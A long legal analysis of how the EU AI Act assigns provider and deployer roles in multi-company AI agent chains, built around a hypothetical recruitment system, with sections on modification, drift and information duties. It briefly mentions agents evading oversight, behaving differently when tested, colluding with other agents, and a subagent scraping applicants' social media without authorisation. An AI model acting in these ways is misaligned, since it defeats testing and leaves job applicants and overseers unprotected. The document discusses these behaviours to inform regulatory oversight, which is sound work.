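Systems can also work together without merging. As Nugteren points out, Article 72(2) calls for providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others. Annex IV likewise calls for the technical documentation to describe how a system interacts with AI systems outside it. These rules would have no purpose if every connection turned two systems into one.

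The definition of a provider is the best guide to a system's boundary. Whether a company is a provider depends on what it supplied, under whose name and for what purpose. The number of agents inside a product matters much less, so a vendor that rebuilds its product from one agent into ten still sells one system.

The Commission's draft guidelines assess linked agents as one system when together they materially influence a decision about a person. Nugteren calls this an "anti-circumvention step", but it does not mean that the combination has only one provider. If it did, a firm that markets a ranking agent under its own name would stop being the agent's provider as soon as a customer connected it to something else, which Article 3(3) does not support.

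### The recruitment case

Suppose five companies take part in the recruitment chain. M supplies the language model. V sells the orchestrator to employers as recruitment software under its own brand. S hosts a subagent that ranks CVs, and T runs the calendar tool. E, a supermarket chain, uses the whole chain to hire staff.

M and T keep the same position however the others organise the chain. M is the provider of a GPAI model, and V does not become the model's deployer by calling it. T's calendar is not an AI system, so T is not an AI system provider. Nannini and colleagues likewise list a calendar as an external system in their inventory of a recruitment agent, alongside email and applicant-tracking software.

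There are several ways to assign responsibility among the remaining parties. Under one reading, the chain of agents is a single AI system and the company that assembles it is the provider. Under another, each separately supplied agent is a system, so whoever calls an agent is its deployer and may also be the provider of the whole chain.

Hacker and Holweg call for a "fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", because interactions between agents create new risks there. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that fixed roles are enough, because some participants do not fit any of them.

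### When V controls every agent

In the simplest arrangement, V designs the whole chain and S is a contractor that runs the ranking subagent to V's specification and for V alone. S's name does not appear in the product, and E buys a single product from V. V is the provider of one high-risk AI system, and E is the deployer of that system.

V, not S, is the provider here, even if S wrote the ranking software, because V had it developed and sells it under its own name. As a supplier, S must still agree in writing with V on the information and help V needs to comply.

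Counting each separately supplied agent as a system does not change the result, because only V offers anything under its own name. Counting every agent as a system, which nothing in the Act requires, would change it. V would then need one conformity assessment for the subagent that ranks CVs and perhaps another for the one that drafts emails, although it sells neither separately.

Nugteren also considers such chains easier to govern. She notes that many current AI products already pass documents to smaller models or coordinate several agents "under unified provider control". Hacker and Holweg's account also points to V as the provider, since they write that the system provider will generally be the company that wraps the model in agentic scaffolding. The orchestration layer is V's own software, so moving oversight there would not bring in another responsible company.

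V probably runs the product on its own servers, but hosting a system for a customer is different from using it. E uses the system when it decides which vacancies to fill, reads the ranking and invites the candidates. If V instead works as a recruitment agency, E might only ask for five suitable people, while V runs the agent and chooses whom to propose. V then uses its own system under its own authority, so it is both provider and deployer. Whether E is also a deployer depends on how far it directs the search.

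Gardhouse and colleagues' concern about uncovered participants has little force here, except in the case of T. But they also identify a problem of knowledge that remains even when one company controls all the agents. Although M and V both have clear roles, V depends on M for information about the model, and M cannot foresee every risk that arises once V gives the model particular tools and tasks.

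### When S is an independent company

Now suppose S sells its ranking agent to many customers under its own brand. V's orchestrator sends applications to S through a protocol such as A2A and receives a ranked list. V has a contract with S, while E has a contract only with V.

S is now the provider of a high-risk AI system, because it markets an agent for evaluating job applicants. Its duties do not depend on whether V's product is also an AI system. Nannini and colleagues take a similar view of AI tools for the police, most of which come from outside vendors. They write that these vendors have a provider's obligations whether or not the police force takes part in the conformity assessment.

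V remains the provider of the product that E buys. It chose S and decided what information S receives and how the ranking affects the invitations. The chain therefore contains two high-risk systems, V's product and S's agent inside it. V sells the chain as one system, but S remains responsible for its own part.

V cannot rely on S's conformity assessment alone. Suppose V's orchestrator shortens an applicant's CV before sending it to S and leaves out the explanation for a career break. S's agent then ranks the applicant lower because of the gap. Both parts work as their documentation describes, but together they disadvantage people who took time off to care for a child. Hacker and Holweg argue that compliance cannot be assessed "in a purely summative manner" and that companies have to test agents in the setting where they will operate. As provider of the whole system, V has a legal duty to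 look for such problems.

### Who deploys S's agent

It is harder to say who deploys S's agent. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", but the Act does not explain what authority means. V is a strong candidate because it chose S, holds S's instructions for use and can end the contract. E may not know that S exists, and it cannot follow S's instructions if it has never received them. Nugteren describes the same problem for users, who see one interface and do not know that the agent has passed questions on to specialist agents.

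There are also good reasons not to make every caller a deployer. Article 25(4) already covers the relationship between S and V, treating V as a provider and S as its supplier. Some deployer duties also make little sense for V. Under Article 26(11), a deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. V has no contact with the supermarket's applicants and does not decide whom to hire, so E is much better placed to tell them.

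Hacker and Holweg do not settle whether calling another company's agent makes a company its deployer. In a passage about changing a system's purpose, they give "the agent builder or agent user" as examples of a deployer. V builds an agent, so the phrase could include it. However, the passage concerns a company that redirects someone else's system to a high-risk use, whereas V uses S's agent for the purpose S intended.

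The better view is that a technical call does not by itself determine who the deployer is. When V builds S's agent into a product for other companies, V integrates the agent, and E is the deployer of the whole product, including S's agent. V would also deploy the agent if it used the rankings for its own purposes, such as filling vacancies in its own office. This interpretation is open to challenge because the wording on authority is vague, and courts have had little occasion to test it because Chapter III does not yet apply. In either case, V should include the relevant parts of S's instructions in its own instructions to E.

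E can be a deployer even though it sees only part of the chain. Article 26 makes a deployer responsible for the quality of input data and for keeping logs only as far as it controls the data or the logs, so a deployer does not need complete technical control. One weakness is that E may have no way to notice that S's agent is treating applicants unfairly.

V cannot transfer its role to E by contract. Even if V's terms of service call E "the provider", the Act's definitions depend on what each company does. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some software companies in the United States have shifted risk management onto users who lacked practical control over the risks. The Act makes this harder, although V and E can still agree on who pays for a fault.

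### When E makes the connection

The roles may change if E connects the agents itself. Suppose E buys V's orchestrator and S's ranking agent under separate contracts. Its IT department links them and decides that the five highest-ranked applicants receive invitations. E uses both products under its authority, so it is the deployer of each. By linking them, E may also have developed a new system and put it into service for its own use, which would make E the provider of the combined system.

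Nannini and colleagues write that a system's deployer may, but need not, also be its provider, and that the two sets of obligations are separate. *Mind The Gap* therefore overstates the case in claiming that the separation of provider and deployer "collapses". E would still have to carry out a conformity assessment as provider and monitor the system as deployer. But the outside check would disappear, because E would have to follow instructions it wrote itself.

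Whether E becomes a provider depends on how much it contributes. If V's product offers a menu of compatible ranking agents and E selects S's, E is using the product as V designed it, so V is the provider of the combination. If E writes the workflow, sets the permissions and decides how a ranking leads to an invitation, it has done a developer's work. Many customers will do something in between, and the Act sets no threshold for how much configuration counts as development.

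V may also have duties for the orchestrator when E builds the combination and is the provider of the whole. According to Nannini and colleagues, the seller of a general-purpose agent platform may have the same obligations as the provider of a high-risk system if a customer puts the platform to high-risk use and the seller has neither excluded such uses nor designed for them. At a minimum, the seller may have to assist the customer as a supplier under Article 25(4). A separate rule in Article 25 covers companies that change the purpose of an existing system.

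According to Nugteren, a deployer in E's position that adds an agent to its existing automated systems cannot easily specify in advance how they should coordinate or what they should log, and it has no standard way to check either afterwards. E may thus become responsible for a combination whose parts it cannot properly inspect.

### Chains that nobody planned

An orchestrator may also choose at runtime which agents to call. Hacker and Holweg count selecting the best-qualified agent for each sub-task among the normal functions of orchestration. If V's orchestrator can search a public directory of agents, it might call S for one vacancy and a competitor of S for the next. Nobody at V or E chose the particular combination, so it has no assembler in the ordinary sense.

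V is still the provider of a product that selects and calls outside agents, and it must manage the risks of that function. Nugteren explains that this duty cannot reasonably extend to testing the system with every possible partner. But as calls between companies become normal, providers will find it harder to claim that the risks of those calls were unforeseeable. V could limit the problem by allowing its orchestrator to call only agents it has checked.

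Not every agent that communicates with V's orchestrator belongs to the recruitment system. For example, an applicant's personal AI assistant might negotiate the interview time. The assistant affects what the orchestrator does, but it works for the applicant, not for E. Its provider is the company that sells it, and it has no deployer under the Act because the applicant uses it privately. The idea that a chain of agents is one system therefore needs a limit, and a common purpose under common direction is a more convincing test than a technical connection.

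In this example, V has to analyse the interaction because its own product is high-risk. Two low-risk agents could influence each other in the same way, and no provider would have to analyse it. Nugteren considers this a gap that the Commission's combined assessment cannot close, because agents under separate control may create risks together without serving a high-risk purpose.

Nugteren proposes distributing responsibility "according to visibility". Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact with others and say where they have not tested this. System providers and deployers would be mainly responsible for testing, because they can see where the agent operates. In the recruitment case, V and E would be responsible for most of the testing. She does not say who would be provider or deployer in a chain that crosses company boundaries. Visibility would be a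 poor test for deciding that, because a company could reduce its responsibility by keeping fewer records of what its agents do.

### Responsibility at the orchestration layer

When several companies supply agents, the orchestrator is often the only component that combines their work. Hacker and Holweg argue that an orchestrator supervising many subagents has "significantly more leverage to propagate risk" than a single agent. For example, if V's orchestrator misreads the job requirements, it passes the mistake to every subagent that works on the vacancy.

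Under the Act, orchestrating other agents does not by itself make anyone a provider or deployer. V is responsible because it sells the orchestrator under its own name. If E instead builds its own orchestrator from free software, E controls the orchestration layer. Hacker and Holweg make a good case for where oversight would be effective, but their argument is not enough on its own to identify the provider or the deployer.

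Their proposals for the AI Act also place no new duties directly on the orchestration layer. They ask for fixed oversight schedules for autonomous agents in high-risk uses, a clearer rule on deployers that become providers, and wider cooperation duties for model providers. They come closer to regulating the layer with a sketch of an "Article 25 for agents", part of the separate regime for base agents, which they do not consider urgent. Under that rule, a company that turns a GPAI model into a base agent would be the provider of that agent, so V could be covered if it sold a general orchestrator.

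Gardhouse and colleagues claim that some participants fall outside the Act's roles. In the recruitment case, this is true of T, but S, V and E all have a role. They consider the position of tool suppliers part of the "many-hands problem", in which many participants share responsibility, control and knowledge. The think tank interface also names this problem among the obstacles to accountability for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues further argue that managing the risks of interacting agents requires information that no participant can obtain alone, which applies even when everybody has a role. For example, S sees the shortened CVs, V sees the calls and their results, and E sees whom it hires.

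### Why an agent cannot be a provider or deployer

Under the Act, an orchestrator that calls a subagent cannot be the subagent's deployer, because the definitions of provider and deployer cover only a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or another body. "Agency" here means a public body, not an AI agent. "Another body" is broader, but its place at the end of a list of people and institutions suggests an organisation of some kind.

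The duties attached to the roles support this interpretation. The provider of a high-risk system must sign a declaration of conformity, keep documents for ten years and answer to authorities that can fine it. Software has no legal capacity to do these things and no assets to pay a fine. Gardhouse and colleagues also read the Act as dividing responsibility between human actors.

In their discussion of contract law, Hacker and Holweg cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate agent, but a tribunal in British Columbia treated it as part of the website and held the airline liable. Model rules from the European Law Institute also attribute a digital assistant's acts to the person who uses it, with some limits. Neither example is binding on how the AI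 Act is interpreted, but both show that the law can hold a person or company responsible even though nobody approved the particular act.

The same approach works for a subagent whose task comes from an orchestrator. E gave the orchestrator a vacancy to fill, and V decided what kinds of task the orchestrator may delegate and which tools it may use. The orchestrator's choice does not create a new participant between E and V. If E uses the chain under its authority, that use includes the steps the software selected.

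### When the orchestrator creates its own subagents

Some orchestrators create subagents when they need them. For the job in accounts, V's orchestrator might create one subagent to check professional certificates and another to compare the candidates' work histories. Each is a new series of calls to M's model, with instructions the orchestrator wrote and a limited set of tools. Each ends when its task is done, perhaps after a few minutes.

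V remains the provider of the whole product and E its deployer, because these subagents are not separate AI systems for the purpose of assigning roles. No company supplies them separately or puts its name on them. They also have no intended purpose of their own, because an orchestrator's message is not among the provider materials that define one under Article 3(12). In the notation y = f(x; θ), the orchestrator has only produced a new input x for the model that M trained.

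The high-risk assessment has to cover V's orchestrator, including the range of subagents it can create. V therefore needs to set limits in advance, such as which data a subagent may read and whether it may contact applicants. If each temporary subagent were a high-risk system of its own, a provider would have to assess and register it before its first use, and a busy orchestrator might create hundreds in a day.

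Hacker and Holweg's case for oversight at the orchestration layer is strongest here, because the subagent that compared the work histories no longer exists by the time an applicant complains. Only the orchestrator's records can show what instructions it gave the subagent and what result it received.

The case is harder when the orchestrator creates a subagent for a task nobody expected. Suppose the subagent searches applicants' social media accounts and estimates their personalities, although V's documentation does not mention this and E did not ask for it. The subagent still has no provider of its own. V is responsible for a product that could create it, especially if the behaviour was reasonably foreseeable. E has to act if it notices the behaviour while monitoring the system.

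Hacker and Holweg raise a related problem under Article 10, which requires suitable training and test data. If an agent starts serving a purpose its developers did not anticipate, the original data may no longer be representative. For instance, V might have tested its product on CVs but never on social media posts. A separate question is whether such behaviour can also count as a substantial modification of the system.

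A temporary subagent can become a system with its own provider if a company keeps it and supplies it separately. E might save the certificate checker, remove it from V's product and license it to another supermarket chain under E's name. E would then be its provider, even though software wrote most of it. The definition requires a provider to develop the system or have it developed, but does not require a person to write the code.

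### How the authors' conclusions differ

| Author | Unit of analysis | Provider | Deployer | Admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker and Holweg | The agent as an AI system; an orchestrator can be a GPAI system | Generally the company that wraps the model in agent software | The person or body that uses the agent | A general-purpose orchestrator is not itself subject to the systemic-risk duties for models |
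| Gardhouse and colleagues | Models and systems along a value chain | Separate providers for the model and the system | The person or body that uses the system under its authority | Tool suppliers fall outside the main roles, and nobody has all the information about interacting agents |
| Nannini and colleagues | The model and the agent as two regulated objects | The provider of the agent, which may differ from the model's provider | The system's deployer, which may also be its provider | The operator of a general platform may be unable to predict its customers' uses |
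| Nugteren | Individual systems and the interactions between them | Each provider for its own system; no provider named for the whole chain | The user of a high-risk system, which may connect it to other systems | No one sees the whole chain when it crosses company boundaries |

Many of these differences arise because the authors have different situations in mind. Hacker and Holweg mostly describe a company that builds an agent on a model, and Nannini and colleagues write for the providers of such agents. Their accounts fit the chain that V controls, where V is clearly the provider. Nugteren focuses on agents from independent companies. Her finding that no one sees the whole chain is consistent with V being the provider of what it sells.

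Analysts disagree about how much M should answer for. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that an orchestrator can influence many other agents, but they think providers of models with systemic risk must foresee and reduce this risk. Nugteren replies, in effect, that tests of a single model's tendencies cannot reveal behaviour that appears only when models interact. Her argument is stronger for agents from different companies. M can test whether its model tends to collude with other agents, but it cannot know how V's orchestrator will shorten a CV before S ranks it.

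Commentators also disagree about whether the present roles are adequate. Hacker and Holweg consider the Act, together with laws on cybersecurity and liability, a "workable regulatory architecture" for now. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's role-based approach "clearly falls short" when different agents interact. They disagree mainly about what regulation should achieve, since both could accept the same provider and deployer in the recruitment case.

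The law has not settled whether V uses S's agent "under its authority" when it builds the agent into a product for E, or how much E can configure before it has "developed" a system of its own. More facts about a particular chain would help to answer these questions, but a court or an authority would still have to decide what the quoted words mean. Commission guidance could reduce the uncertainty in the meantime.

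## How a company's role changes when an agent is modified or drifts

Customers often rebrand an agent, connect new tools to it or give it different work. An agent with a memory can also change without anyone deliberately altering it. Article 25(1) of the Act names three changes that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system. The new provider takes on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. In the examples below, as before, V sells the recruitment agent, E is the supermarket chain that uses it to hire staff, and M supplies the language model.

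### Rebranding

Under Article 25(1)(a), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market if it puts its name or trademark on it. A staffing firm that buys V's agent and sells it to clients as its own software therefore becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed the code. The rule allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, so the firm and V can agree that V will keep carrying out the conformity assessment. The other two routes to becoming a provider do not mention contracts.

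The rule is awkward for agents that talk to people. E might put its logo on the chat window where the agent arranges interviews with applicants. On a literal reading of the rule, E would then have put its trademark on a high-risk system. A more sensible reading is that the rule covers names that present a company as the source of the product, whereas E's logo only tells applicants which employer they are dealing with. The Act has no express exception for this case, so E would be wise to have V confirm in the contract that V keeps the provider's duties.

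### Adding a tool or rewriting the system prompt

Under Article 25(1)(b), a company that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The same technical change can therefore be substantial for one product but not for another.

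Suppose E connects V's agent to a service that searches applicants' social media accounts. The agent now uses data that V never tested it on, and its rankings may become less accurate for some groups. Unless V's assessment covered such connections, E has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. If V had listed the service as a supported tool and tested the agent with it, E would only be using the product as V planned.

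The system prompt is the standing text instruction that the model receives before any user request. Editing it can have a large effect without changing any code or model parameters. Asking for friendlier emails doesn't affect compliance, but an instruction to reject everyone with a gap in their employment history, without showing the rejections to a recruiter, undermines V's bias tests and human oversight arrangements.

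*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), applies the definition to a similar case. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input for the paper's series. In the example, a vendor has assessed a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. A retailer's HR department then also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to be substantial if the vendor did not anticipate them. It is less certain about four smaller changes, for which the definition suggests the following answers.

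| Change | Likely result under Article 3(23) |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies | Unclear, because the purpose expands within a single listed use |
| The retailer regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | Routine if the vendor planned for it and results for different groups stay within tested limits |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Routine within the range the vendor tested, otherwise unclear |
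| The vendor replaces the underlying GPAI model with a newer version | Substantial if this affects compliance and the assessment did not provide for it |

In the last case the vendor is already the provider, so its role does not change, but it needs a new conformity assessment.

A vendor can influence these answers in advance through the scope of its assessment. If V's assessment covers many tools, settings and types of job, customers can change more without becoming providers, but V has to test and document the whole range. A narrow assessment takes V less work but passes more of the risk to customers like E.

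CERRE proposes asking whether a change "significantly" affects a system's performance. The definition in Article 3(23) doesn't include that word, but some threshold is still defensible because the definition refers to compliance, and a slight loss of accuracy does not affect compliance if the system remains accurate enough for its purpose. The threshold would then have to come from the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and sparing companies paperwork is not a sufficient reason to raise it.

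A company that becomes a provider in this way does not have to repeat every test. CERRE notes that the Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, does not require new tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. E would still need V's records of the original tests.

### Pointing a general assistant at job applications

Article 25(1)(c) applies when a company changes the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk in a way that makes the system high-risk. In an example from CERRE, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt template that turns a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has made no technical changes to the chat system.

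The result is less clear if the company gives the same assistant to all its staff, and HR employees use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates but still rank them by hand. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. With a high threshold, an employer could rank thousands of applicants with an assistant that nobody has assessed for that use. A reasonable test is whether the company has organised the use. One recruiter's improvised question is weak evidence of a new purpose, but a shared template, a written instruction to use the assistant for shortlisting or a connection to the applicant database is much stronger evidence.

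E can become the provider this way only if the assistant was not already high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, broad advertising without consistent exclusions can make the assistant high-risk from the start. E would then remain a deployer when it used the assistant for recruitment, and the assistant's maker would have the provider's duties. Which company must carry out the conformity assessment therefore depends partly on how the maker describes its product.

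An agent may also move into a high-risk field without anyone directing it there. For example, a manager asks an office assistant to clear the HR department's inbox, and the assistant starts scoring the applications it finds. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's behaviour. The wording supports this view, because it requires a third party to modify the purpose, and software cannot be a party. If E notices the scores and continues to use them, it has arguably adopted the new purpose. Until then, nobody has clearly become the provider of a high-risk system.

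### What the first provider must hand over

After any of the three changes, the first provider is no longer the provider of that system. V would remain the provider of the unmodified agents it sells to other customers. Under Article 25(2), V must also cooperate closely with the new provider and give it the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance.

The 2024 text did not say what this assistance included. The Omnibus, in the version published by the Council of the EU (2026), adds three items, each of which applies where it is relevant to the new provider's compliance:

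- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties in Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

If E adds the social media tool, V might have to show how it tested the ranking, warn E that the agent tends to misread career breaks, and give E access to a test environment. The word "targeted" suggests that V does not have to give E unrestricted access to its software. The Omnibus also makes breaches of Article 25(2) punishable by fines under Article 99(4). For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. CERRE observes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so in practice E will usually have to ask V for help.

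The first provider is exempt from helping the new one if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product "into a high-risk AI system". This wording fits only the third route, because in the other two the system is already high-risk. V therefore cannot use the exemption to avoid helping a customer that rebrands or substantially modifies its recruitment agent, but the maker of a general office assistant can use it if a customer turns the assistant into a high-risk system.

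The exemption has a drafting problem because it says that "this paragraph" does not apply, and the paragraph includes the sentence that ends the first provider's role. Under a literal reading, a company that prohibited high-risk uses would remain a provider of the system after a customer ignored the prohibition, while a company that prohibited nothing would stop being one. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. The rest of the sentence describes the exemption as a release from cooperating and handing over documents, so the better reading is that it removes only those duties.

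A customer that ignores a clear prohibition then needs a conformity assessment for the system, but under Article 25(2) it has no right to see the system's documentation. It may therefore be unable to complete the assessment, in which case it could not lawfully use the system for recruitment.

### Changes that nobody makes on purpose

Behavioural drift is a change in what an agent does while it runs, caused by memory, feedback, new tools or an updated model, without a deliberate redesign. Suppose V's agent saves notes on which candidates E's recruiters invite. After some months it ranks graduates of two local universities higher because recruiters have often invited them, though nobody at V or E decided that it should.

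Drift of this kind does not normally change anyone's role. Article 25(1)(b) applies to third parties that "make" a substantial modification, and E has only used the product. The definition in Article 3(23) is broader because it does not specify who must cause the change to the AI system. Drift can therefore be a substantial modification that requires V to assess the agent again, while V remains the provider and E the deployer. E's position would be different if E had deliberately filled the memory with past hiring decisions against V's instructions.

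Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, however, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That phrase is broad enough to include an agent that adapts through stored notes while its model's parameters stay the same.

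Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of runtime change:

- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing tools from a documented catalogue and retrieving documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider has foreseen, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.
- **Continuous learning** changes the model's parameters after release. It may be a substantial modification unless the conformity assessment anticipated it.
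- **Emergent drift** includes new patterns of tool use, lasting shifts in memory and strategies for evading oversight. The authors consider this the hardest case, because the provider may not notice it.

### The argument about untraceable drift

From the third category Nannini and colleagues draw their most far-reaching conclusion, that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". Their argument has the following steps:

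1. A high-risk agent has to meet the requirements throughout its life. Article 15, for instance, demands consistent performance over the whole lifecycle.
2. The conformity assessment covers only the behaviour that the provider foresaw, tested and documented.
3. A change that takes the agent outside this range may be a substantial modification and require a new assessment.
4. The provider therefore has to know whether the agent is still within the range.
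5. A provider that cannot detect and describe the drift does not know this, and so cannot demonstrate that the agent complies.

The Act leaves little room for a provider to argue that its agent drifted harmlessly and is still accurate, fair and secure if it cannot prove this, because proof is part of the provider's duties. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and Article 12(2) requires logs that help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. An agent that can drift without leaving any trace in its logs fails Article 12 even if its behaviour has not become worse. This logging requirement is a firmer basis for finding a breach than a general duty to prove compliance.

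Adam Leon Smith, one of the co-authors, describes the conclusion as the current legal position, but the requirements for recruitment agents do not apply until December 2027. An agent already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and a memory that fills up in ordinary use is hardly a design change. This exemption for older systems could therefore cover the agents whose drift is hardest to trace.

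The conclusion also applies only to agents whose drift can't be traced, and a provider can avoid building one. If V fixes the model version and the list of tools and deletes the agent's memory after each vacancy, little change can build up from one vacancy to the next. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that the Act wrongly treats risks as stable after release. But for high-risk agents, the rules on substantial modification do allow for change if someone can trace it.

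### What a provider would have to trace

Nannini and colleagues want providers to keep versions of the agent's runtime state, limit its tool catalogue, make its memory replayable, and automatically compare its behaviour with that in the conformity assessment. For V's agent, the record would include the model version, system prompt, permissions and memory contents at each step, as well as every tool call and its result.

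V can reconstruct the information the agent had when it ranked an applicant, but replaying the run may produce a different ranking, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Reading the Act as requiring identical results would be unreasonable, since few agents could then comply. V can still reconstruct the agent's inputs and actions, which is usually enough to find the cause of a change.

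A company can keep complete records and still miss drift. In the example of the two universities, every log entry may look normal and every ranking plausible. V would discover the pattern only by comparing results over time. For instance, it could give the agent the same 500 test applications each month and check whether the scores for different groups have changed. An agent that behaves differently when tested could pass this check despite having drifted, so V would also need to monitor results from real vacancies.

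### Limits declared in advance

Article 43(4) seems to offer a simple solution, which is for V to declare at the start how the agent may adapt. V could specify that the memory stores recruiters' preferences about working hours but nothing about education or career breaks, that the agent uses only twelve named tools, and that the scores for men and women may not differ by more than a stated amount. Changes within these limits would not be substantial modifications.

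This works for adaptation that V can describe and test. Saying that the agent "adapts to the customer's needs" would not be enough, because it doesn't specify any particular change in advance, so an authority would have nothing to check. CERRE also stresses that learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Declared limits do not refute the argument about untraceable drift, since V still has to know when the agent crosses one. Technical controls can solve part of the problem. If the software cannot call a thirteenth tool, V does not have to check for such a call. But no permission setting can enforce a limit on unequal scores, so V has to measure the results. Providers can therefore comply most easily by blocking the changes that software can prevent and measuring the rest.

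Minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require a periodic check for this, although it acknowledges the extra burden. The same check would suit drift, because each month's shift in the rankings might be too small to matter, but two years of shifts could take the agent far from the version V assessed.

### When an upstream model update causes the change

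M may release a new version of the language model that changes how V's agent ranks applicants. If V chose to switch to it, V made the change and has to decide whether it was substantial. V remains responsible even if M described the new version as an improvement, because a model that scores better on general tests may still treat some applicants worse.

The case is harder when M alters the model behind an existing connection and V does nothing. The better view is that M has modified its own model, for which it has duties under Chapter V of the Act, and that V is responsible for the agent. V chose a connection that allows the model to change without its approval, when it could insist on a fixed version or on notice and time for testing. One could argue instead that M is a third party that has modified V's high-risk system and become its provider under Article 25(1)(b). But V would then stop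 being the provider of the product it sells, and M would become the provider of every high-risk agent built on its model, including many it has never seen.

An update to one AI system can also affect others. In CERRE's hospital example, four vendors supply linked systems for surgical patients. The first system estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and later systems use this estimate to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a change plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not substantial. But the later systems then receive estimates in a different range from the one their vendors tested, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has modified them.

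A provider's declaration under Article 43(4) therefore protects only that provider. If V's product includes an independent company's ranking agent, an update to that agent also changes V's system, and V has to assess that change. In the hospital, no vendor sells the whole combination, and responsibility depends on whether the hospital has become the provider of a combined system.

### Modifying the model itself

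A company can change an agent completely without becoming the provider of its GPAI model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. In CERRE's summary, this means a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

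Scaffolding alone cannot meet this test. New tools, prompts, memory and orchestration involve no training, so they add nothing to the figure. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters with further examples, will rarely meet it either. Suppose M trained a model of 70 billion parameters with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, which puts the threshold at 10<sup>24</sup>. A common estimate of training computation is

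C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. If V fine-tunes the model once on 10,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a few millionths of the threshold. A company that trains a small open model intensively to act as an agent could come much closer.

The two tests have different consequences. V's fine-tuning gives V no Chapter V duties, and M remains the provider of the original model. But the fine-tuning may still be a substantial modification of the recruitment agent, because training on 10,000 CVs is enough to change how the agent ranks people. Computation is also an imperfect measure of risk, since a short round of training can weaken a model's safeguards while staying far below the one-third threshold.

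Recital 97 contains a further exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes. According to CERRE, this exception applies only if the process is not essential to providing a product or service to others, people's rights are not affected, and the model has no systemic risk. If E modified a model heavily enough to become its provider and used it only to hire staff, E would probably not qualify, because recruitment affects applicants' rights.

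### The missing guidelines on substantial modification

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the planned guidance. In June 2026, CERRE described them as still in development, and the Commission appears not to have published a draft by early October. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after release, but none for these guidelines.

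The draft guidelines on high-risk classification only partly help a company decide whether a new tool or prompt is a substantial modification. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the guidelines state that third parties can acquire a provider's obligations through any of the three routes in Article 25(1), but a company needs more detailed criteria to make that decision.

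CERRE finds a useful model in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in a similar way to the AI Act. The test in that guidance is whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks, and the guidance includes examples of updates that do and do not count as substantial modifications. It concerns cybersecurity, so V could borrow its method for assessing an update but would have to develop its own tests for bias, accuracy and human oversight.

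## Tool suppliers and the flow of information along the chain

A company can judge whether an agent is accurate and fair only if it knows how the agent's parts behave, and other companies in the chain hold much of that knowledge. In the recruitment example, M trains the language model, S sells a ranking subagent under its own brand, and V builds both into the recruitment agent that E, the supermarket chain, uses to hire staff. S needs to know which inputs M's model handles poorly, V needs to know when S's rankings become unreliable, and E needs to know which results a recruiter should check by hand.

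| From | To | Provision | What the recipient should get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | S and V | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations | 2 August 2025 |
| S and other suppliers | V | Article 25(4) | Information, technical access and help, as specified in a written agreement | 2 December 2027 |
| V | E | Article 13 | Instructions for use, including known limits on accuracy | 2 December 2027 |

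### What each company must disclose

Article 53(1)(b) requires M to write and update documentation for companies that intend to build its model into their AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, the format and maximum size of its inputs, how it interacts with outside software, and the type and origin of its training data. Known failures and test results are not on the list, so S would have to rely on the general wording about limitations to obtain them.

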